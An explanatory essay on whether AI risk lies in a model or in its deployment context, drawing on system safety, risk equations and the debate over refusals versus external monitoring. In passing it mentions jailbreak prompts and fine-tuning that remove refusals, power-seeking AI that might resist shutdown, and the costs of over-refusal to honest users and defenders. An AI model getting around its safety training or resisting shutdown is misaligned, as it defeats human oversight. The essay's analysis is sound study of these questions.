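# Whether AI Risk Belongs to a Model or to Its Deployment Context

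## Models, systems and the two meanings of hazard

The dangers people attribute to artificial intelligence (AI) include fraud, cyberattacks, accidents and the loss of human control over AI systems. People who want to reduce these dangers disagree about what to examine, restrict or forbid. Some attribute the danger, at least in some cases, to the AI model, which is the trained network, a file of numbers called weights. Others attribute it to the combination of the model with the software around it, the people who use it, the safeguards and the targets.

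Suppose a model that is good at finding software flaws is deployed in three ways. One company offers it through a chat window, with a filter that blocks requests for help breaking into computers and staff who watch for suspicious accounts. Another company builds it into an agent, a program that pursues a goal with little supervision, and gives the agent network access and permission to run commands. Then the developer posts the weights online, where anyone can download, run and alter them.

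The model's weights are identical in all three settings, yet most people would probably call it dangerous as an agent or a download and worry less about it in a chat window. That judgment seems to describe the settings more than the model. Someone else could reply that the model was dangerous all along and the chat window only contained the danger. Both views are reasonable, and their disagreement is partly about vocabulary.

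### The parts of a deployed system

What people call "an AI" is usually a system made of several components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of ChatGPT as a model plus a content filter.

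The scaffold (many papers call it a harness) is the software that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and decides when to retry or stop. A language model on its own only produces text. In the agent above, the model writes a line of text that is a valid command, and the scaffold runs it on a real machine and pastes the result into the next prompt. This loop continues until the scaffold reaches a stopping rule. Without the scaffold, the same line of text would have no effect unless a person acted on it.

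People reach the system through an interface, such as a chat window or a connection that lets other programs send requests. The user may be a novice or an expert, honest or not. Some safeguards against harm are built into the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside it, such as filters, monitoring and limits on who gets an account. The target is whatever the output eventually affects, such as a hospital's network, a voter or a patient, and it often has its own defenders.

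The last item on the list is the institution that runs the system, which decides how many people read the alarms and what happens when one goes off. It is easy to leave out because software diagrams don't show it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing catastrophic AI risk, gives weight to institutional factors such as safety culture, the safety team's resources, the pressure to ship, and operators who stop noticing warnings because there are too many. Everything on the list except the model makes up the deployment context.

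### Risk, capability and propensity

In safety engineering, risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product safety standards. Bengio and colleagues use the same definition.

Under this definition, a harm has a probability only relative to some account of how it could come about. Touzet and colleagues want that account to specify what starts the chain of events, which conditions have to hold, what people do along the way, where a barrier could stop things, and what the final harm is. A file of weights determines almost none of this, so, strictly speaking, an analyst can state a model's risk only for an assumed set of circumstances. This gives the contextual side only limited support, because people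 who call a model dangerous rarely mean "risk" in this sense. They mean something closer to "hazard", or they mean that the model has certain abilities.

A model's capabilities are what it can do when someone has set it up well to try, and its propensities are what it tends to do in a given situation. A locksmith, for example, can open most front doors but normally has no propensity to break into homes. A test of one can mislead testers about the other, because a model that never does something harmful by default may do it readily once someone tries hard to make it, and a model that can do something harmful may hardly ever do it unprompted.

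Neither notion is tied to the weights as closely as it sounds. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", but their definition leaves open which conditions count. Two laboratories could both follow it and report different capabilities for the same weights, if one tests the bare model and the other gives it good tools and a large computing budget. Touzet and colleagues warn that a capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, so developers who publish only the score have not yet estimated the risk.

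### Hazard in the bottle, hazard in the plant

The intrinsic meaning of "hazard" comes from chemical safety. A bottle of concentrated acid is as hazardous in a locked cupboard as it is on a kitchen table, but the risk to anybody depends on whether the acid reaches their skin. Hendrycks and Mazeika use this meaning when they define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm". They call a hazard that a system poses by its very nature an inherent hazard, and their example is the hazardous materials in a chemical plant.

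System safety, the branch of engineering that studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft and power stations, uses "hazard" differently. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a widely used method of finding what could go wrong in such systems, defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in a worst-case environment. A loss is anything the stakeholders find unacceptable, from a death to a failed mission. Examples of hazards are two aircraft flying closer together than the rules allow and a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material.

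For Leveson and Thomas, a hazard must not name a component, so "brake failure" is only a possible cause of one. A hazard must also be something to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" could well lead to a loss, but it is not a hazard because an airline cannot operate without it.

At a chemical plant, the toxic material in the tank is always a hazard in the intrinsic sense. In Leveson and Thomas's sense, the hazard is the plant releasing that material. A release counts as a hazard even if the wind carries the cloud away from everyone, because the cloud would have hurt people in a different wind. Keeping the material in a sound tank does not count, because the plant needs to do that to operate, just as an aircraft needs to fly.

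In the intrinsic sense, the model that finds software flaws is probably hazardous. In the system-safety sense, calling the model hazardous is closer to a misuse of the term, because a model is only a component of a system. The hazard would be something like the system giving a working attack to someone with no right to it. Two people using different senses of the word can therefore agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it is a hazard.

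Writers on AI have not settled on either sense. Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm, which is neither a substance nor a system state. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) define hazards as the attributes of an AI system that might make it intrinsically dangerous, which favors the view that risk belongs to the AI itself rather than to its deployment context. Gipiškis and colleagues instead use "risk source", an element that can give rise to risk "alone or in combination", and note that some other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same thing. Their definition is compatible with both views.

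The two senses of hazard nearly coincide in one of the three settings, the downloadable file. Leveson and Thomas let the analyst choose the boundary of a system, and they advise including the parts over which the designers have some control. With the chat window, the developer controls the filter, the accounts and the monitoring, so the system includes several parts that could prevent the hazard. With the downloadable file, the developer controls very little after the upload, so the system includes only the weights and the decision to publish them. Everything else belongs to the environment, where the method requires the analyst to assume worst-case conditions. A system-safety engineer then asks much the same question about the weights as the chemist asks about a substance, namely how dangerous they are in themselves.

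### The risk equation

Hendrycks and Mazeika connect the intrinsic sense of hazard to risk with what they call a notional equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Hazard here means how severe and prevalent the source of danger is, exposure means how much people, property or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability means how susceptible they are to damage. For example, a company can reduce the risk of a chemical leak by using less dangerous chemicals (hazard), building the plant far from where people live (exposure), or giving the workers protective clothing (vulnerability).

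Invented scores from 1 to 10 illustrate the equation for the software-flaw model. The model has a hazard score of 8. Behind the filtered chat window, exposure is 1, and vulnerability is 2 because the likely targets are companies that update their software every week. When the same model runs as an agent with network access inside a hospital full of old machines, exposure is 6 and vulnerability is 5. For comparison, a weaker model with a hazard score of 2 goes into the same two settings.

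| | Filtered chat window (1 × 2) | Agent on an old network (6 × 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (hazard 8) | 16 | 240 |
| Weak model (hazard 2) | 4 | 60 |

Moving either model from the chat window to the hospital multiplies the risk by 15, while replacing the weak model with the strong one multiplies it by 4. The weak model in the hospital scores 60 and the strong model in the chat window scores 16, which is more or less what the contextual side argues. But this result depends on the scores in the table. If the two settings had scored 2 × 2 and 3 × 2, the move would have multiplied the risk by 1.5, and the choice of model would have mattered more than the choice of setting, so the equation is compatible with both positions.

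Readers should not take the products literally either. Hendrycks and Mazeika state that the "×" only indicates interaction. If the factors really multiplied, the strong model would be exactly four times as risky as the weak one in every setting, and the model's contribution would be fixed. Suppose instead that the filter in the chat window recognises the weak model's clumsy attack code but misses much of what the strong one writes. Exposure there is then 1 for the weak model and, say, 4 for the strong one, whose figure rises from 16 to 64, making it sixteen times as risky as the weak model. The extra factor of four can be attributed to the model, because nothing else changed, or to the filter, because a better one would have removed it. Both attributions are right, and the risk can't be divided between model and filter, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its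 height. One can, however, ask how much the risk changes when the model stays fixed and one other part changes.

The hazard score has a similar problem. The table gives the strong model an 8 in both settings, but perhaps the model can carry out an attack only when a scaffold runs its commands and returns the error messages. A fairer score might then be 3 in the chat window and 8 in the agent, so a number meant to describe the model would also depend on the scaffold.

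Hendrycks and Mazeika also give a longer version of the equation, which divides by the ability to cope with or recover from an accident. They argue that if people lose control of a very capable AI system, that ability may be zero, and the risk has no upper limit. Dividing by zero is slightly odd in an equation whose symbols only mark interaction, but the reasoning is sound enough. Much contextual advice relies on society noticing harm and adapting to it, so it has much less to offer when recovery is impossible.

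### What remains in dispute

If everyone used "hazard" in the intrinsic sense, much of the disagreement would disappear. People who attribute risk to the deployment context could accept that a model with strong hacking skills is hazardous in the way that acid is, and people who attribute it to the model could accept that the risk depends on where the model runs and who runs it.

They would still disagree about how much danger varies between deployment settings and between models. Regulators should focus on settings if these differ in danger far more than models do, and on particular models if a few are far more dangerous than the rest. This is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between cyberattacks and, say, bad medical advice.

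They would also disagree about whether the context will stay fixed. Acid stays where someone puts it, but Matteucci and colleagues worry about AI systems that seek power or resources as a means to whatever goal they have, and such a system could increase exposure to itself. This is why they give the most explicit statement of the intrinsic position. They argue that agent-like behaviour, strategic awareness and long-range planning make AI systems more dangerous "when considered independently from the operator and the context", above all in combination with high capability. They concede that this cluster of properties has no agreed definition or measure, and they still want regulators to look at uses and at how well prepared organisations are. The examples they rate for these properties include self-driving software and a game-playing agent, which are systems more than bare networks. Their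 "intrinsic" therefore means intrinsic to the system, and some of the planning could come from the scaffold.

One main argument for the contextual position comes from Nancy Leveson, co-author of the handbook, who holds that software is not hazardous on its own. The other comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with few exceptions, nobody can settle safety questions by studying a model alone, because whether a request is harmful depends on context the model does not have. Specialists in estimating AI risk have moved at least part of the way towards this position. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) study the whole system, including its tools, scaffolding and interfaces.

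In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either do not help. That is hard to argue with, partly because it addresses where to intervene, which is a slightly different question from where the danger comes from. The answers can differ, as when a town deals with a dangerous river by moving the houses.

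Three practices depend on who is right. The first is the capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and such frameworks typically tie safeguards to thresholds set in advance. Developers test for dangerous capabilities to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, several developers could not rule out, from tests before release, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they changed the deployment context by releasing the models with additional safeguards.

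The third practice is the use-based tier, a legal risk category that depends on what an AI system is for, regardless of what its model can do. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for AI in areas such as hiring or critical infrastructure. But the Act also has a category for models. As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which a regulator can check before anyone uses the model.

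## The system-safety argument that software is not hazardous on its own

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began working on software safety around 1980, when computers were starting to control dangerous machinery directly. *Are You Sure Your Software Will Not Kill Anyone?*, her February 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, addresses several misconceptions, the first being that software itself can be unsafe. She argues that software is an abstraction, so it cannot catch fire or explode. It outputs bits, and whether they lead to harm depends on the machinery that receives them.

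### The control loop

Leveson starts from a diagram that engineers use for almost any controlled system. A controller, which can be a person, a computer or both, has a goal and sends signals to an actuator, such as a motor that moves a flap. The actuator physically changes the controlled process, such as an aircraft in flight. Sensors report the state of the process to the controller, which compares it with the goal and decides whether to send more signals.

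The controller has no direct access to the process, so it relies on a model of the process that sensor readings keep current. In a computer this model is a set of variables, and in a pilot it is a mental picture. ("Model" here has its engineering meaning, not that of a trained network.) According to Leveson, the most common reason a controller does something unsafe is that its model of the process is wrong. Suppose an aircraft is flying normally but the flight computer's variables indicate a stall. The computer issues the command that would save a stalling aircraft, and this puts the aircraft in danger. Nobody could tell from reading the software that the command was dangerous, because it is the right one in a real stall.

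The loop also fits an AI agent with access to a hospital's network. The AI model and its scaffold are the controller, the command line is the actuator, the network is the controlled process, and the returned error messages are the sensor readings. If nothing in the prompt indicates that a server runs the heart monitors, the agent may restart it as it would any other server.

Leveson concludes that only the process that software controls does damage, since physical harm usually takes physical energy and software has none. A nuclear plant's control software, for example, can send the signal that leads to a radiation release, but the plant releases the radiation. She also concludes that certifying each component separately does not show that the whole system is safe, because components can all work as their designers intended and still cause an accident through the way they interact. Engineers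 can still trace a system's hazard to the behaviour of particular components.

By 2026, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson was defining risk by how well a system's controls enforce its safety constraints, such as a pressure that a reactor must never exceed, rather than by probabilities. An AI model on its own has neither constraints nor controls, so its risk is undefined under this definition. She rejects probabilities because risk assessments had ruled out virtually every accident she has investigated. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because accident reports leave out all the systems whose assessments turned out to be right.

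### One gun in two places, one program in two rockets

Leveson's simplest example is a gun. Someone who fires it in the middle of a desert, pointing it away from themselves, harms no one. Doing the same in a crowded mall is very dangerous, even though the gun, its reliability and the action have not changed.

Her software example is the first Ariane 5, a European rocket that veered off course about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that tracks the rocket's position and orientation. The unit's software came from the older Ariane 4, where this failure had never occurred.

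One function in that software aligned the unit before launch and kept running for a while after lift-off, though Ariane 5 did not need it to. The new rocket flew a different trajectory, and a value related to its horizontal velocity grew too large to fit in the 16-bit number the software converted it to. The programmers had not protected this conversion against overflow, so the unit shut down. The backup unit ran identical software, the two failed about one data cycle apart, and the rocket lost its guidance. Ariane 4's trajectory had always kept the value small enough during the first 40 seconds.

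Leveson holds that the software was perfectly safe in Ariane 4 and that the whole system was unsafe in 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board instead attributed the failure to "specification and design errors in the software". I think both descriptions are fair. Nobody had put Ariane 5's trajectory into the unit's specification, which is a mistake about the system. But the code had also lacked protection for the variable on every Ariane 4 flight, and the board found that the engineers who left it out had not fully analysed what values the variable could reach. A careful reader of the code alone could have discovered that the unit would shut down above a certain value, but not whether any rocket would ever reach that value.

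The board recommended changes at both levels. According to the European Space Agency's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, it wanted engineers to switch off the alignment function after lift-off and to test complete systems with as much real equipment and realistic data as feasible.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a second case of reuse. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in its 737 MAX 8 had already performed well in a military tanker, the KC-46. The MAX 8 version differed in ways that nobody explained to the pilots, and fatal crashes followed. This is a less clear example than Ariane because the subsystem itself had changed. The National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the record of a workshop, includes a case involving a trained model. A speaker named Cummings described how Cruise moved its self-driving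 cars into San Francisco without training them enough on articulated buses.

### The argument applied to AI

Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adapts Leveson's lessons to AI. In its most detailed case, the Dutch authorities used a risk-classification system when checking childcare benefits and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of these families fell into debt and lost their homes or cars. Dobbe finds faults in nearly every part of the control loop. The government acted on illegitimate inputs, its model of the process left out the effects of a false accusation on a household, and families had no proper way to contest the decision.

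The algorithms also discriminated by ethnicity and income, which testers could have found by examining the model. So the model was at fault too. But a fairer model would still have flagged some innocent families, and they would have been just as stuck.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses the argument to criticize the first full *International AI Safety Report*, whose glossary defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this comes close to defining reliability, which is not the same as safety. A face-recognition system can work flawlessly for a government that uses it to persecute a minority. Conversely, weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for surprises.

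Kroll and colleagues take a slightly milder position, which I find easier to defend. They accept that responsible design requires good scores on tests of fairness, robustness or alignment, and deny only that such scores establish safety. One of their examples is an algorithm that American health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients spend less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A model could predict spending almost perfectly and do the same harm. This illustrates Leveson's point that software usually causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended.

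The retired Microsoft and Google engineer Jeffrey Snover went further than any of them in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (March 2026), which followed a workshop at MIT on Leveson's methods. He argues that only systems can be safe or unsafe, so the question of whether a model, which is a component, is safe has no answer. He compares a model to a hard disk, which is a terrible place to keep a hospital's only copy of its patient records but works well in a network that keeps copies in three distant data centres.

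Snover also imagines a model whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". He says the model's capability doesn't matter because the system blocks any other output. The same weights could be dangerous in a system that gives diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor.

Snover's practical advice is harder to reconcile with his slogan. He tells engineers to start by learning their components' flaws, and he complains that AI models come without a specification sheet like the one that lists a hard disk's failure rates. But a specification sheet lists the component's own properties. He objects more to the word "safe" than to the idea that a model's own properties affect safety.

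### Energy and sharp edges

Leveson's premise about physical energy does not fit many of the harms people fear from AI. A thief can empty a bank account just by changing numbers in a database. Fraud works by deceiving people, and a network intrusion may only involve copying files. The Dutch families lost their homes because of entries in government registers.

Her method doesn't need the premise. Stolen money is a loss in her sense, just as a crashed aircraft is, and the bank's records can replace the aircraft in the control loop while the rest stays the same. But this gives up part of the original argument. If a database can be the controlled process, then the damage can happen in software, and it is no longer true that software by its nature cannot be unsafe. Only the claim about components and systems remains.

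Leveson qualifies that claim herself. In the Communications of the ACM column, she grants that components can have hazards, such as a valve's sharp edges, which can cut whoever handles it. She sets these hazards aside because they are usually of little interest compared with the valve's part in, for example, a release of radiation. This judgment about importance is right for valves but would be wrong for a component that could do more damage by itself than most of the systems people build around it. Some developers suspect this of their models when they worry about biological weapons.

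The valve's edge cuts nobody until a hand touches it, so strictly speaking this hazard also depends on context. People still attribute it to the valve because hands are everywhere and the edge can cut almost any of them.

### Upstream and downstream safety

System safety also assumes that there is a system to analyse. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* why this is a problem for general-purpose AI. They call the traditional approach, which assesses a product where people will use it, "downstream" safety. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force because it will touch frail people who move unpredictably. The same robot in a factory mainly endangers the maintenance staff, so the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

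Developers of large AI models do "upstream" safety work. They test, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon or escape human control, largely without reference to a particular application. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, while attempts to talk a model out of its safety training can succeed tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say this success rate looks very far from acceptable, but point out that nobody can tell whether it is without knowing the context of use.

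A safety standard for cars allows something like analysing a component for every context in advance. One of the three researchers advised on such an analysis for an electric motor. Some cars would have one motor per wheel, others a single motor on the rear axle, and others a mixture. Covering all the variants was more complicated than analysing one actual car. Unlike the motor, which had a handful of possible arrangements, a general-purpose language model has more possible contexts than anyone could list.

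Dobbe treats this as a fault of the model. If engineers cannot analyse general-purpose AI in a safety-critical setting, they should use something simpler there. That is reasonable advice for a hospital choosing software, but it does not help against a criminal who wants to attack the hospital, since he chooses his own model, builds his own system around it and never has to justify it to a regulator. The developer has to decide whether to release the model before any such system exists, so the instruction to "analyse the system" leaves unclear which system to analyse.

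McDermid and colleagues would like upstream research and downstream engineering to inform each other. Upstream researchers know general ways models fail, such as performing poorly on data unlike their training data. Downstream engineers could turn these into specific questions, such as whether a self-driving car trained on French road signs would misread German ones.

They also tried to translate Google DeepMind's list of dangerous capabilities into traditional safety terms. They found that the items were neither hazards nor failure modes, but were closest to what safety engineers call a "particular risk". The standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts and sends debris through power, hydraulic and fuel lines. So safety engineers have long given some components special attention because of how far their damage can spread, though they still study that damage in the aircraft as a whole.

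### Fragile glass

I think the best reply to Leveson is that a thing can have a property that shows only in some settings. Philosophers call such properties dispositions. A glass vase is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. Bubble wrap would keep a knock from breaking it, but would only "mask" its fragility, because the vase itself would be no tougher.

The same goes for abilities. A swimmer sitting on a train still has the general ability to swim, although she cannot swim there and then. If a model can write working attack code and a perfect filter stops all of it, the model and filter together cannot deliver an attack. The model can still write one, though, as becomes apparent when someone removes the filter. On this view, the gun in the desert was dangerous even though nobody was around for it to hurt.

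A model has an ability if there are conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as an attempt at the task. This adapts a long-standing philosophical analysis of an ability as what someone would succeed in doing if they tried. Requiring only the right output under some conditions would be too permissive, because almost any model could "write" an attack program by copying a complete one from its prompt.

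One can test whether a model is adding by changing the question. A model that answers 57 when asked for the sum of 23 and 34 is adding only if its answer changes when one of the numbers does and stays the same when the question is merely reworded. A model prompted to answer 57 to everything fails the test. The analysis does not depend on whether the model "really" tries, as a person does.

This account explains safety training well. A model trained to refuse harmful requests attempts them less often, but it usually succeeds about as well when it does attempt them. Clever prompts get around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them, which suggests that the model had the ability throughout. The Ariane software likewise had a tendency to shut down that no Ariane 4 flight ever triggered. The account becomes awkward only if the training works so well that no prompt could produce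 an attempt, since it would then be odd to insist that the model still had the ability.

A defender of Leveson has at least two good answers. One is that the boundary of "the model" is partly a convention. The trained network only assigns scores to possible next pieces of text, and it cannot write a sentence until other software picks among them. Drawing the boundary around the weights is sensible because they stay the same while testers vary everything else, but someone could draw it elsewhere.

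The more serious answer is that almost anything is disposed to cause harm under some conditions. A hard disk, for example, can lose a hospital's records, but nobody wants to call hard disks dangerous. To avoid doing so, one has to ask how ordinary the triggering conditions are and how much the component contributes once they hold. The valve's edge does harm under ordinary conditions, which is why people blame the valve. A model that needs a team of specialists and months of work before it can do any harm is more like the hard disk. One that needs a short prompt and a widely available tool is more like the valve. But how ordinary the conditions are depends on the world around the model, so even the dispositional reply has to take some context into account.

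### Danger that does not wait for a trigger

Matteucci and colleagues make a stronger claim than this, at least about future AI. The power-seeking systems they worry about might also resist being switched off, and the danger could escalate, because resources make a system more capable and a more capable system is better able to get resources. Unlike glass, which does not cause the blow that breaks it, such a system might create the conditions under which it does damage.

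If that is right, the AI is no longer the controller in Leveson's loop. When a company's staff monitor an agent and stop it if it misbehaves, the staff are the controller and the agent is the controlled process, where she locates the damage. Snover's hot-dog system is safe only as long as its two permitted outputs are the model's only way to affect the world, and an agent with a command line has many others.

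Matteucci and colleagues compare the properties that worry them to the carbon emissions of power stations, which become dangerous once total generation is large enough. But a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about the same amount wherever it comes from, so context doesn't matter in that example. They would have to show that the same is true of long-range planning. They expected experts to agree broadly on which systems have these properties, but they published only their own ratings, which put ChatGPT at low to medium in 2023. Agents that cause harm without instruction have since given researchers more evidence, but the 2023 argument was mostly a forecast.

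### What survives of Leveson's claim

Dobbe seems to contradict himself. He holds that models "cannot be safe in isolation", yet he has called large language models unsafe by design and "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. If safety cannot be a property of a model, it is hard to see how being unsafe could be one.

He can be read consistently, because the two claims need different amounts of evidence. Showing that a component is safe requires considering every system it might end up in, while showing that it is dangerous requires finding only a few realistic systems in which it reliably makes a serious harm possible. Ariane 4's clean record was almost no evidence about Ariane 5's safety, and a model's good behaviour in one product, or in a laboratory, likewise does not establish that the next product will be safe. This part of Leveson's argument survives, and it does not depend on the premise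 about energy. It also supports Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), who want engineers to return from assuring "safe AI" to assuring "safe use of AI" in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*.

The stronger claim, that software cannot be unsafe, is wrong. If testers give a model ordinary tools and it writes working attacks, they have learned something about its weights that will also be true in the next system, unless something there masks it. Leveson also writes that nobody can determine a component's contribution to a hazard without considering all the other components. She is probably right about the exact size of that contribution, but testers don't need to know it to find out that a model writes working attacks.

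## The argument that a model cannot see what makes a request harmful

In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that training a model to refuse malicious users does not make it safe to release if it can write working attacks. They accept that developers may one day fix jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. But they argue that even a model with perfectly reliable refusals would help many malicious people, because it could not tell who they were.

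### The argument in steps

Their leading example is phishing, the use of emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person using public information. Such an email might mention an urgent project deadline and ask the recipient to open a file. Colleagues routinely send each other the same email for honest reasons. The email is phishing only if the file is harmful, and the model never receives the file.

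The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. For most kinds of misuse, whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it.
2. The person asking can keep that information from the model.
3. A careful attacker can therefore send the same request as an honest user.
4. A model that has only the request to go on must treat the two alike.
5. Refusing both would cost honest users too much, because the requests are for ordinary things such as emails.
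6. So the model serves both, and attackers get help without breaching its safety training.
7. The main defences against misuse therefore have to be outside the model, where more information is available.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute. The fifth step is the weakest because it depends on how much usefulness a model loses by refusing a request, and a model loses far more by refusing to write emails than by refusing to discuss a handful of dangerous viruses.

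The same problem arises in biology. Someone who wants a biological weapon has to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or getting infected, and then spread the result. Most of the questions these steps raise are ordinary ones about synthetic biology, so a model guaranteed never to help make a weapon would have to refuse to help bioengineers too.

Even a model that never wrote a false sentence would be useful to a propagandist. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask the model for an accurate summary of a news story about a death shortly after a vaccination, then add a caption implying that the vaccine caused it.

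### Scope, exceptions and a correction

Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse, which for them includes cheating on homework as well as crime. They think it also applies, though less strongly, to many accidents, biased outputs and similar failures. They exclude cases where people rely on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and agree that studying models makes sense there. One investigation found, for example, that most models often gave wrong answers to questions about elections.

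They also allow exceptions within misuse for content that is bad whatever anyone does with it. Their examples are sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The copyright exception is weaker than they suggest, since the person asking may own the text or have a licence.

The exception for sexual images of children depends partly on the law. The British government wrote in *Reply on behalf of The Rt Hon Peter Kyle MP* (2025) that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal even if AI generated them and they show no real child. If the offence required a real victim, a model would again lack a fact it needed to judge the request. The government had also introduced a bill to criminalise AI models optimised to create these images. The bill would therefore forbid a kind of model as well as a use.

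Sexual images made without the subject's consent were originally on the list of exceptions too. Narayanan and Kapoor corrected the essay in a footnote after a reader pointed out that a model has no information about whether the subject consented. A model can avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Many developers accept that restriction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it is worthwhile, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. A model's lack of context therefore does not settle whether it should refuse, because that depends on how the harm of helping an attacker compares with the harm of refusing an honest user.

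### Ten phishers among ten thousand

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a model for a business email tailored to a named recipient. Ten of them are phishers, and nothing in their wording distinguishes them from the other users. A filter that receives only the text can refuse everyone, no one, or people at random. Refusing at random would stop phishers and honest users in equal proportion.

Now suppose the company also has a monitor that uses each account's history, such as the number of near-identical emails requested and any complaints from other customers. The monitor catches 90% of the phishers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest users.

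| Policy | Phishers stopped (of 10) | Honest users refused or flagged (of 9,990) | Honest users per phisher stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve everyone | 0 | 0 | – |
| Refuse everyone | 10 | 9,990 | 999 |
| Refuse half at random | 5 | 4,995 | 999 |
| Monitor account history | 9 | about 100 | about 11 |

Refusing everyone makes sense only if stopping one phisher justifies turning away 999 honest people. For email it clearly doesn't, but it might if the request were for help making a dangerous virus more contagious. The monitor flags about 11 honest people for each phisher, and a flag can lead to a person looking at the account, which is a smaller nuisance than a refusal. Even so, 100 of the 109 or so people it flags have done nothing wrong.

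The monitor does much worse when attackers are rarer. If one request in a million is malicious, the same monitor flags about 11,000 honest users for each attacker it catches. This rate is probably closer to the one for biological weapons, although catching an attacker there would be worth far more.

The 90% and 1% figures are assumptions, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers published too little for anyone to know how well monitoring worked. They still gave reasons to expect monitoring to work better than refusals. An analyst can take time to look at hundreds of requests from one account, and can sometimes compare them with an attack that has already happened. The comparison helps against a phisher who will try again next week, but much less against somebody who needs to succeed only once.

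False alarms also harm defenders. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, writes that increasingly restrictive models hamper security teams responding to an intrusion, and that attackers face no such constraint. He was writing for Cisco, which sells security products, but his complaint fits the argument, since a defender studying malicious code asks much the same questions as the person who wrote it.

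### What they recommended

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting most defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, this means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which have improved over two decades and work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also recommended that debates about open models focus on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do.

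Their other two recommendations concern red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They argue that testers don't need to check whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes, and should instead find out what new things attackers can do with the best models, so that defenders have time to prepare. Their example is an AI system that could automate a whole attack, from scanning social media profiles to taking over an account and hiding the traces.

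They also wanted outsiders to lead this work. A developer that finds its model giving a dangerous answer can train the answer away and avoid bad press, but if it builds the best possible hacking tool around the model, it may discover that the tool works and that it can't prevent this, so it is better off not finding out. They cited an OpenAI study as an example of too narrow a test. The study compared people who used a language model to look for information about biological threats with people who used only the internet. They praised the comparison, but objected that a few hours of searching is a small part of making a weapon, and that the study did not show whether AI could help someone get a laboratory, reagents and equipment.

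They admitted that defences outside the model shift the burden onto everyone else. For instance, people have to be more careful about what they believe because any video might now be AI-generated. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of this burden, but saw no legal tool to make them do so. As a start, they proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

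### Where an intervention works best

In *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, Cullen O'Keefe replied that the model is sometimes the best place to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that aligning models was not useless, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences outside the model by default, and O'Keefe objects to having a default.

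The invented example suggests he is right under certain conditions. Training a model to refuse is a good choice if few honest people want what it would refuse to provide, or if one success could do enormous harm. The case for refusal is also stronger if malicious requests do look different from honest ones. Many attackers are careless, and in a later essay Narayanan and Kapoor granted that alignment makes misuse harder for casual ones.

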